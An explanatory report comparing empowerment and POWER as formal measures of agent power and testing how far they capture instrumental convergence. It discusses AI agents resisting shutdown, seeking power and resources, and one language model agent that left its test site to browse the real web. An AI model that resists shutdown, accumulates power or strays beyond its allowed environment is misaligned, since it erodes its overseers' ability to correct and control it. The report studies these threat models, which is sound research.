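# Empowerment and POWER: two measures of an agent's power and their bearing on instrumental convergence

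## How the two measures are defined

Empowerment and POWER are two mathematical measures of how much an agent can bring about from its current situation. Both rest on the ordinary idea that an agent has power to the extent that it could do many different things if it had reason to. Money gives power in this sense because it serves almost any purpose, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most purposes are out of reach. Empowerment counts the outcomes that an agent can reliably produce and observe, while POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word) averages how well the agent could do over many possible goals.

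### The thesis that called for a measure

AI safety researchers became interested in measuring power because of a prediction about advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. On this account, a goal-seeking system will model its own workings and improve itself. It will make its goals explicit as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and protect that function from modification. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

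The argument does not depend on the agent's goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that let people switch it off score very low against its goal. A capable enough robot would therefore act to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody had programmed it to want to survive.

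Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it the wording that later work uses. According to the thesis, some means raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so they are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unaltered), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He allows exceptions, since an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and an agent without efficient technology may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, whereas filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among humans that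 hardly anyone has a drive to pursue.

The instrumental convergence thesis claims that certain means are useful for most goals and that agents will therefore pursue them. Bostrom connects the two claims through intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. A measure of power bears directly on the first claim, but drawing conclusions about behaviour takes further argument. Both claims are imprecise, because "a wide range" could mean nearly all goals or just many of them. POWER was an attempt to make them exact. Empowerment predates both Bostrom's paper and the one that introduced POWER, and came out of research on adaptive behaviour in animals and robots.

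### Environments, goals and optimal value

A common way to model an agent's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that still matters. In a deterministic MDP, each action has only one possible result in a given state.

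A reward function adds a goal to this bare MDP. It assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. The simplest kind is an indicator reward, which gives 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, so the goal is to be in that state. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. At γ = 0.9, the same stream is worth 10. A discount rate near 1 therefore describes a patient agent.

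A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The optimal value of a state s under a reward function R, written V*(s), is the greatest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain starting from s. It depends on both whether and how soon the agent can reach a goal. For example, suppose the environment is deterministic and the reward is 1 in a single state d steps away and 0 elsewhere. If the agent can stay in that state once it arrives, the optimal value is γ^d/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This value falls as d grows and is 0 if no path exists.

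### Empowerment

Empowerment uses states and actions but no rewards. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a single quantity that any organism or robot could use to tell good situations from bad ones, whatever its body or task. Their examples included high status in a group of chimpanzees, money, and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player). They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without simulating the rest of their lives with and without it.

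To turn this into a number, Klyubin and colleagues borrowed from the theory of communication. Think of a sender who chooses a signal X and a receiver who observes Y. Before Y arrives, the receiver is uncertain about it by some amount, the entropy H(Y), which information theory measures in bits: one bit for a fair coin, two for a fair choice among four options. Someone who knows X is uncertain about Y by a smaller or equal amount, H(Y|X). The difference is the mutual information between the two:

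I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a person sets a two-position switch by tossing a coin. If the lamp it controls always follows the switch, the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random, the mutual information is 0, no matter how often anyone flips the switch.

Mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. For example, someone who never touches a working switch transmits no information through it. Channel capacity is the greatest mutual information achievable under any probability distribution over the sender's signals, so it depends only on the channel.

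Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensor later reads. In the n-step version, the signal is a sequence of n actions and the receiver is the agent's own sensor n steps later:

E_n(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_n; S_n), starting from state s,

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do and says nothing about what it does do. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of 0. For Salge and colleagues an empowerment of 0 is equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent that maximizes empowerment avoids death without any separate instruction to do so. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that goals are completely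 absent from the definition.

In a deterministic world with a sensor that reads the whole state, the formula collapses to a count. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the proof, which is short. Once the action sequence is known, the final state is certain, so H(S_n|A₁, …, A_n) is 0 and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final state. That entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, and it equals the logarithm only when all of them are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by choosing one action sequence for each reachable state and picking among those sequences at random with equal odds. Hence

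E_n(s) = log₂(number of states reachable from s in exactly n steps).

On an endless square grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for one step and log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, for two. Noise lowers empowerment, because two action sequences whose results overlap count as less than two options.

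### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019; NeurIPS 2021) starts from the dispositional view in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function represents a goal, and the optimal value V*(s) measures how well the agent can achieve that goal from state s. The natural first attempt at measuring power is to average V*(s) over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D.

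The agent gets its goal first and follows the best policy for that goal, and POWER then averages the results over goals. Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that had to fix its policy before learning its goal would expect a reward of 1/2 per step, whatever its state or policy. Anything above 1/2 comes from being able to adapt to the goal, which is what POWER is meant to measure.

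Turner and colleagues note two defects in average optimal value. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, R(s), which the agent cannot control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because more and more future rewards count at nearly full weight. In a state the agent can never leave, average optimal value under the uniform distribution is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 50 at γ = 0.99, though the agent has no control over its future in either case.

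The corrected formula subtracts the present reward and rescales what is left:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The factor in front divides by the total discounted weight of all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which turns a sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the reward per step that the agent can expect to secure from the next step onward, averaged over goals. It stays finite as γ approaches 1. It cannot exceed the highest reward of any state, averaged over goals, and it equals that bound if the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there.

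### Three states under both measures

A small deterministic environment from the same paper illustrates the formulas. From a starting point, the agent can go to a left region, a right region, or a terminal state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues treat terminal states as a common way to represent shutdown. One state in each region is of interest, and each has a single neighbour. From either state, the agent can stay put or step to the neighbour. It must return immediately from the left state's neighbour, but it can stay in the right state's neighbour indefinitely.

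Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A single draw then averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3.

In the shutdown state, every future step brings the same reward, so POWER is 1/2. In the right state, the agent moves to or stays in whichever of two states has the higher reward and collects that reward forever, so POWER is 2/3.

The left state takes a little more work. Divide the future into pairs of steps. On the first step of each pair the agent can be in whichever of the two states is better, for an average of 2/3. On the second step it is in the left state regardless, for an average of 1/2. The second step in a pair has γ times the weight of the first, so

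POWER(left) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5. When the neighbour is the better state, the agent can enjoy it only every other step, and POWER drops accordingly. The loss is larger for a patient agent. As γ falls towards 0 only the next step counts, and the left state comes level with the right at 2/3; as γ rises towards 1 it sinks to 7/12, or about 0.58.

Empowerment for the same states is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. From shutdown it can reach only one, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. From the left state it can reach two states in one step or any larger number of steps, because it can wait in the left state and move across on the last step. Empowerment there is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The right state also has an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon.

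| State | POWER at γ = 0.1 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 | n-step empowerment, every n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Left (neighbour must be left at once) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1 bit |
| Right (neighbour can be stayed in) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 bit |

Empowerment is measured in bits and POWER in reward, so only their rankings of states can be compared. Both measures rank shutdown last, but empowerment ties two states that POWER separates. A longer horizon does not break the tie, because n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent can be after n steps, while the left state's drawback concerns where the agent can be over a series of steps.

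### What each measure takes as input

Computing either measure requires the environment's transition probabilities. Empowerment requires them only for the next n steps, so an agent can compute it from local knowledge, which is part of its appeal for Salge and colleagues. POWER depends on optimal values, which can involve every state the agent might reach.

Empowerment also depends on the choice of horizon, which can change how states compare. In the example above, an agent in the left state's neighbour has only one move, so its one-step empowerment is 0, the same as in shutdown, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit, the same as in the right state. Turner and colleagues object that the horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future, though Ji and colleagues use a variant that replaces the fixed horizon with a discount factor.

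The other input to empowerment is the set of variables that the sensor reports. Choosing them means deciding which differences between outcomes count, even though the measure specifies no goals. Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect of this choice by placing a box on the endless grid and computing five-step empowerment. With no box, the value is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, in every cell. With a box that the agent can push and whose position it can sense, the value rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because paths that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the sensor doesn't report the box's position, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere, though the agent can still push the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of variables explicit by defining the sensor as a matrix that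 selects which parts of its future state an agent seeks to control.

POWER depends on a discount rate and a distribution over reward functions. In the example, the discount rate sets how far the left state falls behind the right, and changing the distribution can overturn the ranking. The uniform distribution used there favours no state in advance. If D instead puts all its weight on the indicator reward for shutdown, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1, while the left and right states, from which the agent cannot reach shutdown, have 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, so their theorems compare states across most rearrangements of a distribution rather than under just one.

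## Where the two measures agree and where they part

In the three-state example, the left and right states have equal empowerment at every horizon but unequal POWER. Turner and colleagues collect cases like this in an appendix that argues against using empowerment to measure power in MDPs. They object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and they show that letting the horizon n grow without limit doesn't always settle it, because in some states empowerment alternates forever between even and odd horizons.

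Suppose an agent starts in a hub with two rooms and must alternate between entering a room and returning to the hub. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, because it can choose which room it ends in, and 0 over an even number, because it always ends in the hub. Empowerment therefore has no limit as the number of steps grows. The hub's POWER under uniform rewards equals the left state's at every discount rate, so it approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

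The two measures can also differ when two states have equal empowerment at every horizon but one gives the agent more control over its path. For example, suppose the agent passes through one of two intermediate states and then settles in one of two final states. From the first starting point it can choose each state independently, while from the second its choice of intermediate state determines the final one. Both starting points have an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon, because the agent can reach either of two states at each step. But if the only rewards are in one intermediate state and the final state that the other intermediate state leads to from the second starting point, only an agent at the first starting point can collect both. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.67 at the first starting point and 0.62 at the second.

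### Counting whole paths

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment can be repaired, and suggest measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to its whole trajectory under a stationary policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). In a deterministic environment, this means counting paths instead of endpoints. From the left state, the agent can stay put or alternate between that state and its neighbour, which makes two paths. From the right state, it can also move to the neighbour and remain there, which makes three.

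The tie also breaks if the agent may act differently on each visit. Over two steps, an agent in the left state can stay twice, stay and then cross, or cross and then return. These three paths give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent in the right state can also cross and then stay, so it has four paths, or 2 bits. The gap widens with the horizon. At ten steps, the left state has 7.17 bits and the right state has 10.

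Later work has developed the idea in two directions. Ordinary empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance, which underrates the agent's power in a noisy world. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) lets the agent react to what it observes along the way. Its main example is a grid where a narrow bridge, with deadly water on both sides, leads to a large open area. At each step, wind may push the agent onto a random neighbouring square. Ordinary empowerment falls on the bridge because many action sequences fixed in advance end in the water, so an agent that always moved towards higher empowerment would never cross. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. Letting the agent react brings empowerment closer to POWER, which already assumes that the agent can respond to each state it enters.

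However, process empowerment still concerns only the final state. In a deterministic world it equals ordinary empowerment, so the left and right states still tie. It can also overstate an agent's control, because it measures how well actions and intermediate observations *together* predict the final state. Suppose a coin toss puts an agent permanently in one of two rooms, and its actions have no effect. Its two-step process empowerment is 1 bit, because the first observation reveals the final state. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity includes the influence of noise, but they keep it because a standard algorithm for channel capacity extends to it.

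Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure that covers the whole trajectory and allows the agent to react along the way. At each step, they measure how much knowing the agent's actions improves a prediction of the next state from the states so far. They sum this over all steps and take the maximum over all the ways the agent could behave. The coin toss scores 0 on this measure, and in a deterministic world the measure equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths.

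Counting paths removes the ties that Turner and colleagues objected to, but it creates a new disagreement with POWER. Suppose that at a fork, the agent must immediately enter one of two rooms and can never leave it. Under uniform rewards, the fork and the right state both have a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. At horizon n, however, the fork has only two paths, or 1 bit of trajectory empowerment, while the right state has n bits. The right state's additional paths move back and forth between the two states. They increase trajectory empowerment but not POWER, because no reward function over states makes moving back and forth better than settling in the better state.

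### Bounds for a single decision

The two measures differ most when there is noise, which the examples so far mostly leave out. In the simplest noisy case, the agent takes a single action and ends up permanently in one of N outcomes. Action a leads to outcome g with probability P(g|a). The goal is one of the N outcomes, chosen uniformly at random, and the reward is 1 in that outcome and 0 in the others.

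For a given goal g, the agent takes the action with the best chance of reaching g. If it succeeds, it collects a reward of 1 at every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front of POWER cancels this amount, so the discount rate drops out:

POWER = p = (1/N) · Σ_g max_a P(g|a).

POWER is thus the agent's best chance of reaching each outcome, averaged over all N outcomes. It ranges from 1/N, when the agent's action makes no difference, to 1, when the agent can reach whichever outcome it chooses with certainty.

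Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use nearly the same quantity to measure the power of a human whom an AI system should empower. For each possible goal, they take the discounted probability that the person would attain it when pursuing it. They raise each probability to the exponent ζ (zeta), add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. For a single decision by a fully rational person, with ζ = 1 and no discounting, the result is log₂(Np). They prove that empowerment cannot exceed this value.

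The proof compares each action's outcome distribution with a reference distribution. The reference probability of an outcome is the highest chance any action gives of reaching it, divided by Np, the sum of these highest chances over all outcomes. No action makes an outcome more than Np times as likely as under the reference distribution, so the outcome carries at most log₂(Np) bits about the action on average.

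A lower limit comes from the theorem in which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment with goal attainment. Suppose someone gives the agent a goal at random, and an observer sees the outcome and guesses that it was the goal. The guess is right with probability p. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain an observer with this success rate can remain. The remaining uncertainty is at most h(1 − p) for whether the guess was wrong, plus (1 − p) log₂(N − 1) for which other goal it was. Here h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is binary entropy, the uncertainty about an event of probability x. The observer started with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so the outcome must have carried at least the difference. Since the goal affects the outcome only through the action, empowerment must be at least as large. The two results together give

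log₂ N − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1) ≤ empowerment ≤ log₂(Np).

This combination of the two results is this report's own calculation. The measures agree at the extremes, since both limits on empowerment are 0 at p = 1/N and log₂ N at p = 1. In between, POWER restricts empowerment to a range. For N = 4, empowerment is between 0.21 and 1 bit when POWER is 0.5, between 0.64 and 1.49 bits when it is 0.7, and between 1.37 and 1.85 bits when it is 0.9. A state with p = 0.9 therefore always scores higher on both measures than a state with p = 0.5. If the states have p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, either could have more empowerment.

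The full theorem of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues covers decisions over many steps and puts two more quantities between the lower limit and empowerment. The first, "goal revelation", is the information that the trajectory carries about the agent's goal, and it is at least as large as the lower limit. The second is the information that passes from the agent's actual behaviour into its trajectory. It is at least as large as goal revelation and no larger than empowerment, which is the information that would pass under the best possible signalling behaviour.

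### A reversal

The two measures rank the following two states, both with N = 4, in opposite orders. In state A, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty but can't reach the other two. In state B, the agent can aim at any one of the four outcomes, hitting it with probability 0.7 and landing on each of the other three with probability 0.1. State A meets the upper limit exactly, and state B meets the lower one.

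| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.64 bits |
| POWER, equally likely indicator rewards | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, ζ = 2, no discounting | 1 bit | 0.97 bits |

An agent with one randomly chosen goal is better off in B, where it succeeds 70% of the time instead of 50%, while an agent that wants its actions to have predictable effects is better off in A. Empowerment is higher in A because B's occasional misses make it hard to tell from the outcome which action the agent took. A miss lowers POWER only because the agent fails to reach its goal.

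The uniform version of POWER ranks B higher by a small margin, because the agent often gets a decent reward even when it misses. The ranking depends on how reliably the agent hits its chosen outcome in B. Let r be the probability that it does, with the rest divided equally among the other three outcomes. POWER ranks B higher once r exceeds 0.5 under indicator rewards, and once r exceeds 2/3 under uniform rewards. Empowerment ranks B higher only once r exceeds about 0.81. At r = 0.6, POWER therefore ranks B higher under indicator rewards but lower under uniform rewards.

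The last row of the table suggests that part of the dispute is about how much to value certainty. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 because they think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. They suggest ζ = 2, and at that setting a measure based only on the chances of attaining goals agrees with empowerment by a narrow margin.

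### Control over things that no goal concerns

The bounds assume that every outcome is a possible goal. Without that assumption, empowerment can be high even when no goal is attainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person in a hub wants to enter one of four rooms. A robot decides whether the person's commands control the doors or a board of seven switches, which has no bearing on any of the person's goals.

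If the switches respond, the person can flip any one of them or wait, so there are eight options at each step. Over three steps, trajectory empowerment is 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits, yet the person can't enter any room. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or wait throughout. These 13 paths give 3.70 bits, and the person can attain any goal. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches. More switches or more steps widen the gap without limit, although choosing among four goals never takes more than 2 bits.

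The reversal also holds if we count final states instead of paths. After three steps the switches can be in any of 64 arrangements, and the open doors lead to only five final positions, including the hub. Ordinary three-step empowerment is therefore 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors.

POWER avoids this mistake if its reward distribution ignores the switches. With equally likely indicator rewards for being in each room, POWER is 0 when the switches respond and 1 when the doors do. But a distribution that draws a separate reward for every state also attaches rewards to the arrangements of the switches, as if the person might care about each one. Under independent uniform rewards, POWER with working doors is 5/6, or 0.83, the expected best of five draws. With working switches it is at least 8/9, or 0.89, because the person can choose the best of eight arrangements on the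 first step and then wait. So POWER, like empowerment, is higher with working switches, and this holds at every discount rate. POWER avoids the mistake in the first case because someone has built knowledge of which differences matter into the distribution. Empowerment could use the same knowledge if its sensor reported only the person's location.

### Agents that don't know the best action

Both measures give an agent credit for options it may not know how to use. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say a ticket buyer has the power to win. They propose a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. This variant rises as the agent learns more about its environment.

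The issue matters most when the agent is a person using a machine. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface that lets a person request either of two goals. It delivers the requested goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. They then swap the connections, so that requesting one goal produces the other. A person who doesn't notice the swap goes from a 90% success rate to 0%. But if the two requests are the only actions, empowerment stays at 0.9 bits, and POWER with an indicator reward for each goal stays at 0.9. The best chance of reaching each goal hasn't changed, because someone who knew about the swap could make the other request.

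Heitzig and Potham's measure can reflect the difference because it uses a model of how the person actually behaves. Its upper limit on empowerment no longer holds once the model allows for mistakes. In one of their examples, a robot chooses how many options to offer a person, each leading to a different outcome. Empowerment always increases with the number of options. But if the person is 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular alternative, their measure with ζ = 2 peaks at 19 options. Beyond that, the growing chance of error outweighs the benefit of more choice.

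### How closely the measures track each other in practice

The examples above are built to produce disagreement, so they don't show how common it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this in 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Every state offered a single decision with eight actions and five outcomes, all of them possible goals, with probabilities drawn at random. Within each environment, the researchers ranked the states by empowerment and by the lower limit from Fano's inequality. That limit rises strictly with p in this setting, so it puts the states in the same order as POWER does under equally likely indicator rewards.

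The average rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.58, which means they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. They put the other fifth or so in opposite orders, even though, as the researchers note, the setup favours agreement because it contains nothing like the useless switches. Average empowerment was 0.59 bits, between an average lower limit of 0.27 and an average upper limit of 1.23.

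*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) makes a related comparison for AI agents that browse websites and use software tools. It measures the information that an agent's action carries about a randomly chosen later state. Unlike true empowerment, this quantity reflects how the agent actually acts, so it depends on the agent's skill as well as its situation. The paper compares it with average discounted task reward, which resembles the variant of POWER for imperfect agents, except that it averages over a benchmark's tasks.

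The experiments on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic web tasks, covered four models from 2024 and 2025 on four kinds of site. On three of them, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which was still higher than for any of the simpler measures tested, such as the variety of pages visited.

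Some of the mismatches resemble the useless switches. On a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in about 40% of its attempts and browsed the real web, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping with the tasks. A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. On its airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 ranked in the same order on both measures. On its retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the estimate counted these as influence over the environment.

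## Whether either measure captures instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls the instrumental convergence thesis's claim about usefulness "Goal Realization" and its claim about behaviour "Goal Pursuit". Thorstad doubts that Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization. Money would serve many of a person's goals, for example, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law.

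Empowerment partly supports Goal Realization. In the single-decision case with N equally likely goals, an agent with E bits of empowerment can achieve an average success rate of at least 2^E/N. With four possible goals and 1 bit of empowerment, it can succeed at least half the time. But empowerment is defined without reference to goals, so it can't be used to derive what agents with different goals would do. An agent built to maximize empowerment does seek power, but only because its designers made power its final goal, whereas instrumental convergence concerns agents with other final goals.

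POWER averages over goals, so it can be high because a few goals benefit a great deal. Instrumental convergence depends on how many goals make an action the best choice. Turner and colleagues therefore add another quantity, optimality probability, which is the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution.

The earlier environment has a left region, a right region and shutdown. If rewards are again independent and uniform, and the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, going right is optimal for 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. These figures would change under a different reward distribution.

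### Counting the permutations of a goal

To get a result that holds for any starting distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. The set of reward functions this produces is the original function's orbit. Similarly, the orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of all its rearrangements.

The example environment has eight states: the starting point, shutdown, and three in each region (an entrance and the two states it leads to, described earlier). The orbit of an indicator reward contains eight goals, one for each state. Three of them favour going left, three favour going right, and two favour neither. Under a reward function that gives 0 in one state and 1 in all the others, the goal is to avoid that one state. Going right is better if the state to avoid is the left entrance or the left state that the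 agent must keep returning to. Going left is better only if the state to avoid is the right entrance. The other five cases are ties, so twice as many of these goals favour going right as going left.

Turner and colleagues say an inequality holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its reverse. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because the three-three tie is enough. In the example, the count for right is never the lower one, whichever reward function one starts from.

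To see why, we can treat each policy as an option, described by the discounted time the agent would spend in each state. At γ = 0.5, staying in the left state forever puts a weight of 2 on that state, while alternating puts 4/3 on it and 2/3 on its neighbour. Swapping every state in the left region with its counterpart on the right turns each left-hand option into one that exists on the right. The same swap doesn't turn every right-hand option into one that exists on the left, because the agent can remain in the right state's neighbour but not in the left state's. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones.

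Suppose that going left is better under some reward function R, and let R′ be the same function after the swap. Writing v for the best value an action can lead to,

v(right, R′) ≥ v(left, R) > v(right, R) ≥ v(left, R′).

The first and last steps hold because anything the agent can do on the left under either reward function, it can match on the right under the other. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. The swap leaves the value of shutdown unchanged, so if left is the best of the three actions under R, right is the best under R′.

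Proposition 6.9 generalizes this argument. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach the states involved only through those two actions, then the action with more options tends to be optimal at every discount rate. That action also tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the other action. The copy must be exact, including any probabilities, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy.

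### Avoiding shutdown

Their result on shutdown, corollary 6.14, needs less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximize average reward over an endless future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on where it ends up. Suppose it can choose between several states in which it could stay forever. For any given one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to settle elsewhere. This again follows from swapping rewards, because if settling in one state is best, exchanging its reward with that of another makes settling in the other best.

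An agent might still pass through a state in which it doesn't settle, but it can't leave shutdown, which is a terminal state. Avoiding shutdown in the long run therefore means never entering it, so Turner and colleagues conclude that average-reward maximizers tend to avoid it.

The tendency can be much stronger than a bare majority. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, and the agent can reach and remain in any of k states, including shutdown, then shutdown is the best of them at most 1/k of the time. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 blog post, Turner gives an example from tic-tac-toe with uniform rewards over final positions. One move keeps the game going and leaves five final positions open. For a very patient agent, that move is optimal 50% of the time, while each move that ends the game at once is optimal 10% of the time.

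### When more POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which the agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or northeast to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are uniformly distributed and the discount rate approaches 1, going northeast is optimal 2/3 of the time, even though going north leads to more POWER.

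The following layout produces these numbers. The agent can stay in the northern state forever or move to the northeastern one, where it must choose one of two terminal states. From the northern state it can settle in any of three places, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. From the northeastern state it can settle in only two, for an average of 2/3. But going north makes sense only if the northern state is the best of the three, and for the other two-thirds of goals it only delays the agent.

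POWER and optimality probability agree at a fork between two actions, where each action leads to long-run outcomes that the other rules out and one action's set of outcomes contains a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. But showing that an action increases POWER doesn't show that most agents would take it.

### Which means the theorems cover

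The theorems cover only some of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. They cover survival when the environment represents shutdown as a terminal state, and keeping options open when the copy condition holds. They don't cover resource acquisition, though Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The model leaves out goal preservation. The reward function never changes and the agent always acts optimally for it, so no action could alter or protect the agent's goal. Cognitive enhancement has no role either, because the agent already sees the full state and knows the best policy. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the theorems and describes them as formalizing instrumental convergence in MDPs. That description is reasonable for survival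 and keeping options open, but too broad for the instrumental convergence thesis as a whole.

### Objections

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow worries that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivially true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Gallow's example that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then of course it is useful. The worry partly applies to POWER as evidence for Goal Realization, because a state's POWER is defined as its average usefulness. It applies much less to Goal Pursuit. The detour example shows that the definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it, and the orbit theorems identify conditions under which they tend to.

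Thorstad has three objections of a different kind. One is that the theorems support the wrong premise. To show that AI threatens humanity, one must show that agents want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just that they want some power. Thorstad calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make such an agent harder to stop, but doesn't explain why it would want to disempower anyone. It might do so to keep its options open, but Thorstad replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering people could also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. The objection therefore counts against their conjecture about resources and against broader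 uses of the theorems, but not against the theorems themselves.

Thorstad also argues that the threat might be easy to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain copies of those in the left and right regions, so by proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. In the earlier example with uniform rewards and a very patient agent, replacing shutdown with a ten-state Dreamland raises the share of goals that favour that option from 24% to 76%.

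One could accept this result, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it abandons counting states. The reply seems right, since an agent whose goal concerns the outside world would have no reason to prefer one dream state to another. But predicting its behaviour then requires knowing which differences between states matter to its goal. The useless switches in the previous section raised POWER for the same reason, by adding states whose differences would not matter to such a goal.

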